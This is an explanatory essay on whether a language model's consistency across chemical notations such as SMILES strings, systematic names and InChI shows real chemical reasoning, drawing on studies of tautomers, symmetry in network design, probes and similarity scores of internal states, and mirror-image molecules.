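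The illustration works only if each witness has some credibility. If two witnesses guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, they will both be right 25% of the time and both be wrong 25% of the time, so their agreement doesn't make their answer more likely to be right. The same is true of a model that guesses in each notation.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) asked whether a more coherent set of statements is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. They separately proved that it is not, on any probabilistic measure of coherence, even if the sources are independent and somewhat reliable. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that we can rank only some sets by coherence. Olsson took the results as a case against relying on coherence.

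Defenders of coherence have replied in two ways. Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven argued that coherentists can reject some of the proofs' conditions, including what must be held equal in the comparison. Staffan Angere argued that coherence can still be a useful rule of thumb even if it guarantees nothing. Neither reply gives much support to a consistency test by itself, because the dispute usually assumes independent sources, and two answers from one model are not independent.

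*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends coherence on grounds specific to language models. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, measured using the model as it was after its first training on general text. Preferring coherent behaviour prevents a model from fitting a small set of correct answers too closely. The paper argues that this original model is the best practical guide because it was trained on the largest available sample of data. If so, the training data connects coherence to truth, and the connection is only as good as the data on the subject in question.

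*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for a coherent set of labels without using correct answers. In one experiment, the researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which of two poems was better. Nothing the model had learned about good poems would reveal this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. On another task in the same paper, human labels were perfectly consistent with each other but only 60% accurate.

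## How much knowledge of the subject must be supplied in advance?

Comparing a model's answers across notations requires enough chemistry to know which notations represent the same molecule. Researchers disagree about whether the model also needs some chemistry built into it. Some would design models so that changing a molecule's notation cannot change the answer, while others expect models to learn this consistency from enough data.

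### When are two notations equivalent?

Rewriting aspirin's SMILES string from the acid end changes only the order in which the atoms are listed, so a program can confirm that both strings describe the same molecule by comparing their networks of atoms and bonds. In other cases the networks differ, and a chemist has to judge whether the difference matters, which can depend on the question being asked.

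| One notation | The other notation | The answers should match | The answers may rightly differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` | Aspirin with the ring's double bonds moved round by one, `CC(=O)OC=1C=CC=CC1C(=O)O` | Any question about the substance | None |
| Pyridin-2-ol, `Oc1ccccn1` | Pyridin-2(1H)-one, `O=C1C=CC=CN1` | How much dissolves in water? | Does the structure contain an OH group? |
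| Aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | Its sodium salt, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)[O-].[Na+]` | What does the drug treat? | How well does it dissolve in water? |
| The name (R)-carvone | `CC1=CCC(CC1=O)C(C)=C`, without marks for handedness | How many carbon atoms does it have? | What does it smell of? |

The bond between the two ring carbons that carry the side groups is single in the first aspirin string and double in the second. Read literally, the strings describe different molecules, but chemists treat them as the same molecule because electrons are shared around the whole ring. Lower-case notation avoids having to choose where the double bonds go. Capitalizing the letters without adding double bonds would change the molecule. For example, `c1ccccc1` is benzene, but `C1CCCCC1` is cyclohexane.

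Pyridin-2-ol and pyridin-2(1H)-one are tautomers, forms of a compound that turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves and the double bonds shift. A solution in water contains both, so they share one measured solubility. InChI, the layered code that begins with the chemical formula, gives them the same identifier. *International chemical identifier for reactions (RInChI)* says that sharing an identifier probably doesn't matter for reactions in water, but that chemists may sometimes need to tell tautomers apart.

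Standards differ on which structures count as the same molecule. *InChI version 1.06* describes the goal as one InChI for every molecule and one molecule for every InChI. According to *Machine-Readable Structural Information Is Essential for Natural Products Research*, guanine, one of the bases in DNA, has 16 tautomers, each with its own SMILES string, and all 16 share one InChI. Whether that meets the goal depends on whether guanine counts as one molecule or 16. *Translating the InChI* found that the standard software gives different InChIs to keto and enol forms, which are another kind of tautomer.

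The choice of rule can change a consistency score even when the data stay the same. *On InChI and evaluating the quality of cross-reference links* used InChI to check whether linked records in chemical databases describe the same structure. When the researchers switched on optional rules that treat more tautomers as the same structure, including keto and enol forms, the links became significantly more consistent.

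The salt and the carvone string differ from their partners in more than notation. Aspirin's sodium salt lacks aspirin's acidic hydrogen and dissolves far more readily. Carvone has two mirror-image forms, and the R form smells of spearmint while the other smells of caraway. A chemist who reads the name should say spearmint, but one who reads the string should say it could be either, because the string doesn't specify the form.

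### How a wrong pairing penalises correct answers

Suppose a tester asks whether each of 100 compounds dissolves readily in water, once by name and once by SMILES string, but in ten cases has paired the name of a poorly soluble acid with the SMILES string of its sodium salt. A model that is always correct will answer no for those ten names and yes for the ten strings. The tester will record 90% consistency and blame the model for the missing 10%. A model that ignored the sodium and the charge could score 100%. Training the correct model with a penalty for disagreement would push it towards mistakes.

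Saadi and Wang avoided this by removing salts from their set of drugs. Yan and colleagues kept them, but in their published example both notations list the same separate ions, so the pair is equivalent. Tautomers are harder to control because PubChem, where they looked up most names, converts structures to a preferred form. *PubChem chemical structure standardization* compares these forms with the ones InChI produces. Of 37.9 million substances whose two forms differ, 80.2% differ in the choice of tautomer. A name from a database may therefore describe a different tautomer from the string the tester looked up. This would be harmless in a question about solubility, but a model predicting a reaction might write the product in the form it was given, and exact matching would then count the two answers as a disagreement.

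### What "familiar" concedes

Yan and colleagues apply their principle only to chemically equivalent notations, which excludes pairs such as the acid and its salt. They also require the notations to be "familiar", and so concede that a reasoner has to learn a notation before its answers in that notation count as evidence about whether it understands chemistry.

The condition makes the principle more plausible but harder to test. If mismatched answers were enough to show that a notation was unfamiliar, no model could violate the principle. A tester needs separate evidence that the model can read each notation, such as correct answers when it is asked to count rings or find the distance between two atoms. GPT-5 did well at finding distances from both SMILES and IUPAC names, so its mismatches on other questions would be harder to attribute to unfamiliar notation.

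### Building the invariance into the model

Invariance has a compact definition:

f(g·x) = f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the model, g is a change that should not matter, and g·x is the input after the change. For molecules, g might be a reordering of the atoms. Aspirin has 13 non-hydrogen atoms, which can be listed in 13! (about 6.2 billion) orders. An invariant model gives the same output for all of them.

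*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) uses a related property called equivariance, f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that the output transforms with the input. For example, when a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same but the forces on its atoms rotate with it.

A graph neural network can be invariant to the order of the atoms by design. It receives a molecule as a set of atoms and the bonds between them. A toy version works like this:

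1. Each atom starts with a number for its element, here 1 for carbon and 3 for oxygen. The network ignores hydrogen.
2. Each atom adds its neighbours' numbers to its own.
3. The network adds up the results for all the atoms and calculates its answer from the total.

| String | Atom values after step 2, in the order written | Total |
|---|---|---|
| `CCO` (ethanol) | 2, 5, 4 | 11 |
| `OCC` (ethanol) | 4, 5, 2 | 11 |
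| `COC` (dimethyl ether) | 4, 5, 4 | 13 |

Both strings for ethanol give 11, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Dimethyl ether has the same atoms as ethanol but gives 13, because the total also depends on how the atoms are bonded. If step 3 instead multiplied each value by its position in the string before adding, the two ethanol strings would give 24 and 20. Real networks use long lists of numbers, repeat step 2 several times and learn the formulas from data, but they can keep the order-independent sum.

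This design handles only the changes that the designer anticipated. If the network treats single and double bonds differently, the two patterns of double bonds in aspirin's ring are different inputs and may get different answers, unless software first marks the ring as aromatic. The network also can't take the word "aspirin" as input, so something else has to turn the name into atoms and bonds.

Fine-tuning and the penalty for disagreement failed to make Yan and colleagues' models both consistent and accurate. They concluded that better models should "readily incorporate prior knowledge" of their subject, as graph neural networks do. Brehmer and colleagues give a reason this might also help accuracy. An equivariant network starts with only the functions that respect its built-in symmetry as candidates, rather than virtually every function, so training has fewer wrong candidates to eliminate.

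### Can data and scale teach it instead?

The alternative is data augmentation, training the model on altered copies of each example. For text, the copies could be different SMILES strings for one molecule. However, most careful comparisons between built-in and learned symmetry concern objects in three-dimensional space, where the alteration is usually a rotation.

Brehmer and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict how solid objects move and collide. One was standard and the other was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. With little data the equivariant model did much better, but augmentation closed the gap when the standard model could train thousands of times on altered copies of the data. With practically unlimited data and equal computation, the equivariant model's error was still about half the standard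 model's at every compute budget they tried. They caution that they tested only one problem and counted computation in an idealised way. Two models with the same nominal budget could differ tenfold in actual training time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained graph networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, and fitted the error to a power law:

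error ∝ C^(−γ)

C is the amount of computation used in training. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry and 0.40 for eSEN, the most elaborate equivariant network. Ten times as much computation would therefore cut the error by about 28% for the first network and 60% for eSEN.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a training penalty in place of a built-in symmetry, much as Yan and colleagues penalised disagreement between notations. The penalty required about six times as much computation per example and left γ unchanged. They conclude that researchers should not leave models to learn symmetries on their own, but acknowledge that they tested only one simple penalty and worked at an academic scale.

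Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) got a result more favourable to learning in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They gave a nearly unmodified transformer the coordinates of atoms but not the bonds, and they did not build in rotational symmetry. With a billion parameters, it was about as accurate as a six-million-parameter version of eSEN trained with the same amount of computation. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with an average similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

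These findings don't directly contradict those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. Matching eSEN at one budget doesn't show which model would improve faster at larger budgets. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left standard transformers out of their comparison because training became unstable as the transformers got larger.

In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer so that rotating a molecule would change the model's internal state in a predictable way. After training on a million molecules, its average error on forces was 255 units, compared with 600 for the same kind of model trained with augmentation alone. With four million molecules, the two predicted energies about equally well, but the new method still predicted forces better. How a model is taught a symmetry therefore seems to matter most when data is scarce.

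The best-known model to drop built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with other molecules. AlphaFold 2 used reference frames and angles specific to each of the amino acids that make up proteins. AlphaFold 3 instead works directly on the coordinates of atoms, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*. According to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, the part of AlphaFold 3 that builds the structure abandons almost everything people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

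But AlphaFold 3 still receives a good deal of prior knowledge through its input, including which atoms share a bond and how the sequences of related proteins line up. *A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation* (Gurev and Rumbell, 2025) describes a smaller model that also receives prior knowledge this way. The model has no built-in rotational symmetry and beat one more than twice its size at predicting the shapes of molecules, but its input included how many bonds separate each pair of atoms. Removing a symmetry from the architecture therefore doesn't remove the chemical knowledge supplied in the input.

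### The order of the atoms

For SMILES, the order of the atoms is a more useful comparison than rotation, and the two sides largely agree on order. Both of Brehmer and colleagues' transformers were order-independent from the start, as was the step in which Elhag and colleagues' model combines its atoms into a single prediction.

Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer position labels, which a sentence needs but a set of atoms doesn't, to test whether it could learn to ignore the order of the atoms. Shuffling the atoms after training changed the predicted energy by less than 5% of the model's usual error. They still don't recommend leaving this symmetry to training, because it is easy to build in.

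The order of the characters in a SMILES string shows which atoms share a bond, so a model can't ignore it and has to learn which differences in order matter. A large training set may not be enough for this if it contains only one string for each molecule. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, studied a chemistry model trained on canonical strings for roughly 110 million molecules. Valid strings with the atoms in another order disturbed its internal states more than strings with errors did. This is evidence for augmenting the training data with other strings for each molecule, or at least against relying on scale alone.

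No simple operation like a rotation or a reordering turns the name "aspirin" into the molecule's SMILES string, so there is no symmetry to build into a network that reads both. The model has to learn the connection, or another program has to supply it.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) calls the choice between built-in and learned equivariance "an ongoing debate". The evidence so far favours building in a symmetry when it is exact and easy to impose, such as symmetry under reordering the atoms in a graph. Whether to build in rotational symmetry seems to depend on the architecture, the data and the budget.

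### Letting chemistry software do the conversion

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and have other software convert every name and string for a molecule into one canonical SMILES string before it reaches the model. The prior knowledge is then in the software, where chemists can inspect and correct it.

The model will inherit the software's errors and omissions. O'Boyle describes a method that converts a structure into an InChI and back before writing the SMILES string, so that many tautomers get the same string. The method discards the original structure, so the model can no longer identify which tautomer the user drew. Tautomers that InChI doesn't recognise still produce different strings.

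Conversion can also add information that wasn't there. Many reactions use an equal mixture of left- and right-handed molecules. *International chemical identifier for reactions (RInChI)* explains that its format can't express how the handedness of one part of such a molecule relates to that of another, so it has to assign a definite handedness arbitrarily. A model that took the assignment literally could give the same precise answer about the wrong form every time.

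A standard form may also be unfamiliar to the model. Structures that software recovers from an InChI often show amides, a common chemical group, as imidic acids, which chemists rarely draw. *PubChem chemical structure standardization* notes that InChI's structures were not meant for scientists to look at. A language model has probably seen few of them, so a conversion that makes its answers perfectly consistent could also make them less accurate.

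### Consistent before any training

Before training, a graph neural network's parameters are random numbers. If software gives it the same graph for "aspirin", the IUPAC name and every SMILES string, its answers will all match, even though it has learned nothing. Its consistency will still be 100% after training, so the score can't measure what the network learned.

Averaging a language model's answers across notations gives the same guarantee. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that aspirin is soluble when it reads the name and 40% when it reads the SMILES string. A program that always asks the question in both notations and reports the average will return 65% whichever one the user provides. The program is consistent, but the model still gives different probabilities for the two notations.

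The shuffling test by Kreiman and colleagues is more informative because their labelled transformer could have failed it. Passing shows that the model learned, to a close approximation, that the order of the atoms doesn't matter. This is only one fact about molecules, and a model could learn it without learning which molecules dissolve.

Building in more chemistry, as Yan and colleagues advise, may well produce better models, but it will make their consistency scores weaker evidence of what they have learned. Consistency is still informative across changes that the models were not built to ignore. A network that ignores the order of atoms can still predict different solubilities for pyridin-2-ol and pyridin-2(1H)-one, since their bonds differ. If it predicts the same solubility for both members of many such pairs, and different solubilities for compounds that really differ, it has probably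 learned some chemistry that its designers did not supply.

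## Do a model's internal states show one concept behind several notations?

Two models can give identical answers about molecules for different reasons. One may look up a separate stored answer for each notation, like a small version of Ned Block's machine. The other may turn every notation for a molecule into the same internal state and answer from that. A consistency test gives both the same score, but they would respond differently to a correction. Correcting the first model's stored answer for "aspirin" would not change its answer for aspirin's SMILES string. Correcting how the second model uses its state for aspirin would change its answer in all three notations.

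Researchers who can read a model's activations can look for this difference directly. The table lists three tests, from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Predicts a property of the molecule from the internal state | The information may take a different form in each notation |
| Transfer | Learns to predict the property from one notation's states, then applies the same rule to another's | The model may not use the information when it answers |
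| Intervention | Changes the state and checks whether the answers change as expected in every notation | What the state represents |

### Probes and similarity scores

Researchers usually decode a state with a probe, the kind of program that Burns and colleagues trained to look for truth. A simple probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. The researcher fits the weights using some of the molecules and tests the probe on the rest.

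Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers. When the input is a name, the first number is positive for soluble molecules and negative for insoluble ones. When the input is a SMILES string, the second number follows this pattern and the first is unrelated to solubility. A probe trained on names will then classify names perfectly but do no better than guessing on SMILES. The model passes the decoding test in both notations but fails the transfer test.

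Similarity scores compare states without singling out a property. Cosine similarity compares two states directly, and is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of states. Let X have one row for each molecule, containing the model's state for its name, and let Y have the states for the SMILES strings in the same order. After subtracting each column's average, the version that Usama and Chang (2026) use in *Convergence Without Understanding* is

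CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and is high when molecules with similar states in one notation also have similar states in the other. Take four molecules whose states consist of a single number, and let the states for their names be 1, 1, −1 and −1:

| States for the SMILES strings | CKA |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 1 |
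| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0.8 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 |

In the last row, every SMILES state is the opposite of the state for the name, yet CKA is still 1, because it ignores reflections, rotations and overall scale. Ignoring these differences makes sense when comparing different models, whose numbers have no common order, but it makes CKA too loose a test within one model. A probe that had learned from the names that 1 means "soluble" would be wrong about every SMILES string in that row, so a high CKA doesn't show that the model passes the transfer test.

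### Meaning shared across languages and formats

Most of the evidence for shared states comes from ordinary language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model trained on many kinds of input has similar internal states when it processes inputs with similar meanings, whatever their form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines knowledge from sight, hearing and other sources.

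Researchers compared the internal states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their professional Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that don't match. A sentence and its translation had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. The states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were also more alike than those for unrelated expressions, though the difference nearly vanished in the later layers.

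Two texts can produce similar internal states because they share words, even if their meanings differ, and one comparison controlled for this. It paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that lists Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. It then swapped the two names in the notation, which keeps the same words but makes Evelyn the seller. The sentence's state was still closer to that of the correct version, except in the oldest model, BLOOM, which did little better than chance. A similar control in chemistry could use ethanol, `CCO`, and dimethyl ether, `COC`, whose strings contain the same characters in a different order.

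Wu and colleagues also used internal states derived from English words to alter arithmetic written in numerals. Given "4=1+", a model should continue with 3. They took the difference between the states that lead to the words "three" and "two" and used it to push the prediction from 3 down to 2. At the most effective strength, the models completed more than 90% of 846 such sums in the form "4=1+2+1". The models wrote the lower number and then added the missing 1, so the intervention had affected the calculation as well as the next word.

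Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they approximated part of the model with a more interpretable network, which breaks internal states into features that often correspond to recognisable words or ideas. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

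The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The model passes the intervention test here because its answers changed as the new questions required. But the researchers had to make the synonym features about four times as active as normal before the answer changed. They also selected these examples from their successes, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

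In a broader check, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active in a model when it read paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. Anthropic describes the shared features as evidence of "a degree of conceptual universality".

The shared state could still be a translation into the model's strongest language. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English for the next word than to the Chinese. But sharing doesn't seem to require a dominant language. BLOOM was trained on a more even mix of languages, and no language dominated its middle layers, yet its states for translations were still similar. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*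 (2025) also reports shared states in models retrained on different mixtures of languages, even without English or any other dominant language.

None of this establishes that language models connect a drug's name with its structure. Saadi and Wang could rarely match the state for a name with the state for the right SMILES string. Their result differs from the one for translations partly because they used a stricter measure. They required the right string to be more similar than every other string, while Wu and colleagues required a translation only to be more similar than the average mismatch. The easier measure might have found some similarity between names and SMILES too. That would be a reason to distrust it, since a slight average similarity is little use to a model that has to recognise a particular drug.

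### The same pattern in different words

Physicists sort problems by the law that solves them, even when the problems involve different objects. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for something comparable inside models. They wrote short sequences with the same pattern from two vocabularies that share no words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA.

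In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, CKA between the two vocabularies rose. Probes trained to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary also became better at recognising it in the other, while probes for the words themselves became less accurate. Because the vocabularies don't overlap, the probes can't have succeeded by recognising particular words. Qwen3-8B therefore passed the transfer test, and four other models showed the same general trend.

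The evidence that the model uses these states is less direct. Zhang and colleagues disabled attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Reasoning accuracy fell most when they disabled the heads that seemed to combine information, which are concentrated in the middle layers. Because this method removes whole components, it shows that the middle layers matter but not that the shared state for ABBA produces any particular answer.

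A model can also find the ABBA pattern just by comparing the words in its input, so the experiment is more like reading two SMILES strings than reading one SMILES string and a common name.

### Inside a chemistry model

Kenneth and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study MolFormer, a model that reads SMILES. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each internal state as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and learns to reconstruct the original state from that list. Here it turned each of MolFormer's 768-number states into 3,072 features and kept only the 128 strongest, which makes each feature easier to interpret.

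Many features responded to particular atoms, and in later layers more of them responded to an atom together with its surroundings. Some appeared to combine in different ways to represent different chemical groups. The acid group in aspirin activated one feature for a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen and another for a carbon single-bonded to an oxygen. An amide, which has a nitrogen in place of the single-bonded oxygen, activated the same double-bond feature and one for a carbon bonded to a nitrogen.

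The features also contained information about drugs. Simple probes using them outperformed probes using MolFormer's original states or standard chemical descriptors on 16 of 21 prediction tasks. In the probe that predicted whether a molecule causes mutations, the most influential feature responded to nitrogen atoms bonded to other nitrogens, an arrangement common in chemicals that damage DNA. MolFormer therefore passes the decoding test for several properties, using features that make chemical sense.

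The states were less stable when the researchers rewrote a molecule's string. They compared the canonical string for each of 20,000 molecules with up to five reordered strings. The canonical and reordered strings often activated different features, although features active for both had similar strengths. In the early layers, most features with large changes tracked positions in the string. One became weaker when the same molecule's string began with nitrogen instead of carbon. The changes seemed to spread from these features to later layers.

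Reordering disturbed the states more than errors did, but the comparison is uneven because reordering can move nearly every character while an error may change only one. The most relevant errors involved aromatic rings, where changing an atom often left the states fairly similar. Kenneth and colleagues therefore suggest that the features encode that an atom is in an aromatic ring but not which atom it is. If so, the states don't reflect some differences in structure, in addition to varying somewhat with notation.

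One feature in the last layer was more active for both reordered and faulty strings, and may detect strings that are not in standard form. A feature that tracks notation isn't by itself evidence against a shared concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that it shares between languages and separate features for the language of a question, which it needs to answer in that language.

Kenneth and colleagues didn't test whether changing the features changes MolFormer's predictions, but they describe two 2025 studies that used autoencoder features to control which molecules other chemistry models generate. One of these, by Varadi and colleagues, also found a signal for how many more bonds an atom can form, which influences the bonds the model predicts. A carbon atom normally forms four bonds however the molecule is written, so this signal reflects chemistry more than a record of position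 does. But a model also needs this information to write valid SMILES, so it might use the signal only to follow the notation's grammar.

### Do different models come to share a picture of the world?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the broader claim that as models become more capable, their internal states converge on a common statistical model of the world, even if the models differ in design and training data. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text might organise the same scenes in similar ways because both kinds of data come from the same reality. If that shared reality is why their states are similar, the similarity would be a sign that the models have learned about the world.

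Usama and Chang tested whether this similarity extends to reasoning. They used 16 language models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems divided equally among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. The main analysis compared every pair of 14 models. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The models were therefore more alike on problems that most of them failed, the opposite of what we would expect if similarity came from representing reality correctly.

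Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods of calculation give the right answer, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. On common sense, the difference between hard and easy problems was only 0.007, so the pattern is clear in two of the four subjects.

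Untrained models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Random parameters contain no knowledge of the world, so much of the similarity must come from the models' common architecture. The trained models' average of 0.612 is also far below their scores on either the hard or the easy problems, so the scores evidently depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them.

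Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and applied each probe to another model's states. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome, so the shared information was slight. Removing it changed 1.5% of answers on the few problems that every model solved and 5.5% on a larger set. Usama and Chang conclude that models share this information without using it much to answer. However, information that predicts whether an answer will be correct is different from the information needed to work it out, so removing the predictive information could leave the answer unchanged even if the model relied heavily on its representation of the problem.

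Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, scored agreement between models one sentence at a time. Language models agreed most on predictable sentences about everyday scenes and least on technical and biomedical text, fragments and web clutter. This makes it risky to treat similarity as a general sign of failure, though it doesn't contradict Usama and Chang, because a predictable sentence isn't the same as an easy question.

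The similarity scores are also in dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise the scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairings, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the disappearance may result from how the correction treats the best score over many layers, which leaves convergence in overall structure an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures relations and distances separately, both among neighbours and across the whole set, because representations can match in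 one without matching in the other.

### From several models to several notations

Usama and Chang compared different models given the same text, whereas a test of consistency across notations compares one model's states when it is given different texts. Their figures therefore don't show whether a model's states for "aspirin" and its SMILES string are alike, or whether they are more alike when the model is wrong. Two models could represent the same problem similarly even if neither connects a drug's name to its structure. Usama and Chang's finding about architecture also doesn't apply directly to different notations, because two untrained models given the same sentence receive much the same information, while "aspirin" and its SMILES string have almost no text in common.

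A similarity score still needs a comparison. A CKA of 0.9 between the states for names and for SMILES strings would mean little without the scores for an untrained copy of the model and for the trained model with the names and strings mismatched. The untrained copy might score above zero, because large molecules tend to have both long systematic names and long strings. A researcher could also compare how similar the states are for molecules on which the model's answers agree across notations and for those on which they disagree. If the states were equally similar in both groups, their similarity would not explain the agreement.

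### A shared state with no chemistry in it

Internal evidence can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. A model could be consistent across notations by looking up a separate answer for each one. Changing what it stores for one notation would then not affect its answers in the others. If a well-designed intervention does change the answers across notations, it rules out separate lookup, at least for the questions tested.

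But a program with no understanding of chemistry can pass all three tests. One example is the program that answers yes whenever a molecule's canonical SMILES string has an odd number of characters. Its internal state is the canonical string:

- A probe could count aspirin's carbon atoms from the string, so it passes the decoding test.
- The string is the same whichever notation the user enters, so it passes the transfer test.
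- Replacing aspirin's string with that of another molecule makes the program answer as it would for the other molecule, in every notation, so it passes the intervention test.

The program does have one state behind several notations, but the problem is how it uses that state. Agreement between a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses them as a chemist would, just as a high consistency score doesn't show that its answers are about the molecule.

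A stricter intervention would change one chemical fact and check the new answers against chemistry. For example, a researcher might alter a model's state for aspirin so that it represents a methyl group in place of the acid's hydrogen. The model's answers should then be that the molecule has ten carbon atoms instead of nine, has no free acid group, and no longer dissolves much better in alkaline water. These answers should be the same in every notation, and answers to unrelated questions should not change. The character-counting program would fail this test because its answers depend only on the length of the string.

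Failing a test is not conclusive either, because the probes and scores described here mainly detect simple relationships. A model might connect two notations in a more complicated way, or at a layer the researcher didn't examine. In the example with two numbers, a later layer could use the first number for names and the second for SMILES to produce the same prediction about solubility. A probe trained on names would miss this connection, but an intervention on the later layer could still reveal it.

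## What does consistency tell us about claims that models reason scientifically?

Yan and colleagues hold that rigorous chemical reasoning gives the same conclusion in every familiar, equivalent notation. Their claim makes this invariance necessary for such reasoning, but does not imply that it is sufficient, or enough by itself. Similarly, a molecule must contain nine carbon atoms to be aspirin, but many other molecules also contain nine.

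Invariance is clearly not sufficient for scientific reasoning, since the program that only counts the characters of a canonical string is perfectly invariant. It is more plausible that invariance is necessary, but as a requirement on a particular piece of reasoning rather than on the reasoner. A chemist who misreads one long SMILES string may give mismatched answers and still be able to reason scientifically. The case against a model is much stronger if its answers rarely match across notations it can read.

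Reasoning about molecules also requires several things that a comparison of notations doesn't measure.

### Telling mirror images apart

A scientist's conclusions have to change when the relevant facts do. Mirror-image molecules are a good test of this because their written forms differ so little. SMILES marks the handedness of a molecule such as the amino acid alanine with `@` or `@@`. The marked atom's other neighbours, taken in the order the string lists them, run anticlockwise for `@` and clockwise for `@@` when seen from the atom written just before the marked one. Systematic names instead use the labels R and S, which depend on how the neighbours rank by atomic number.

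| String | Molecule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | L-alanine | S |
| `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` | L-alanine | S |
| `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O` | D-alanine | R |

The first two strings list the nitrogen and the acid group in opposite orders, but their marks also differ, so both describe L-alanine. A model that reads `@` as S and `@@` as R will get the second string wrong. A model that ignores the marks and always answers S will be consistent about L-alanine but wrong about D-alanine. To get all three strings right, a model has to work out the arrangement or have memorised the strings.

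*MOLECULARIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the first mistake. Some models, in their written reasoning, relied on the `@` and `@@` characters instead of applying the ranking rules.

To test whether a model is sensitive to handedness, a tester has to ask about something that depends on it, such as the R or S label. The two mirror-image forms of alanine have the same melting point and dissolve equally well in water, so a model that predicted different solubilities for them would be wrong.

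### Changing one atom or bond

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*, made larger changes. They took molecules from chemistry models' training data and produced variants at a controlled graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes to atoms and bonds that turns one molecule into another. For example, replacing one carbon in benzene's ring with nitrogen is a single edit. The tasks included predicting a molecule's drug-likeness score and converting structures to IUPAC names and back.

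Even one edit could substantially reduce performance. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable only in a narrow region around the molecules they trained on, which suggests that some of their success on the original molecules came from memorization.

The drop doesn't show that the models were insensitive to the edit. An insensitive model would repeat its old answer for the new molecule, but a model can also fail by changing its answer incorrectly. Some edits may also make the task harder. For example, changing one character of benzene's string changes the name from "benzene" to "pyridine", so a model that names only benzene correctly may not know the word "pyridine".

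Basing each prediction on structurally similar molecules repaired some of the damage. This works because similar molecules tend to have similar properties, so it probably helps least where a small structural change makes a large difference, as with the smell of carvone.

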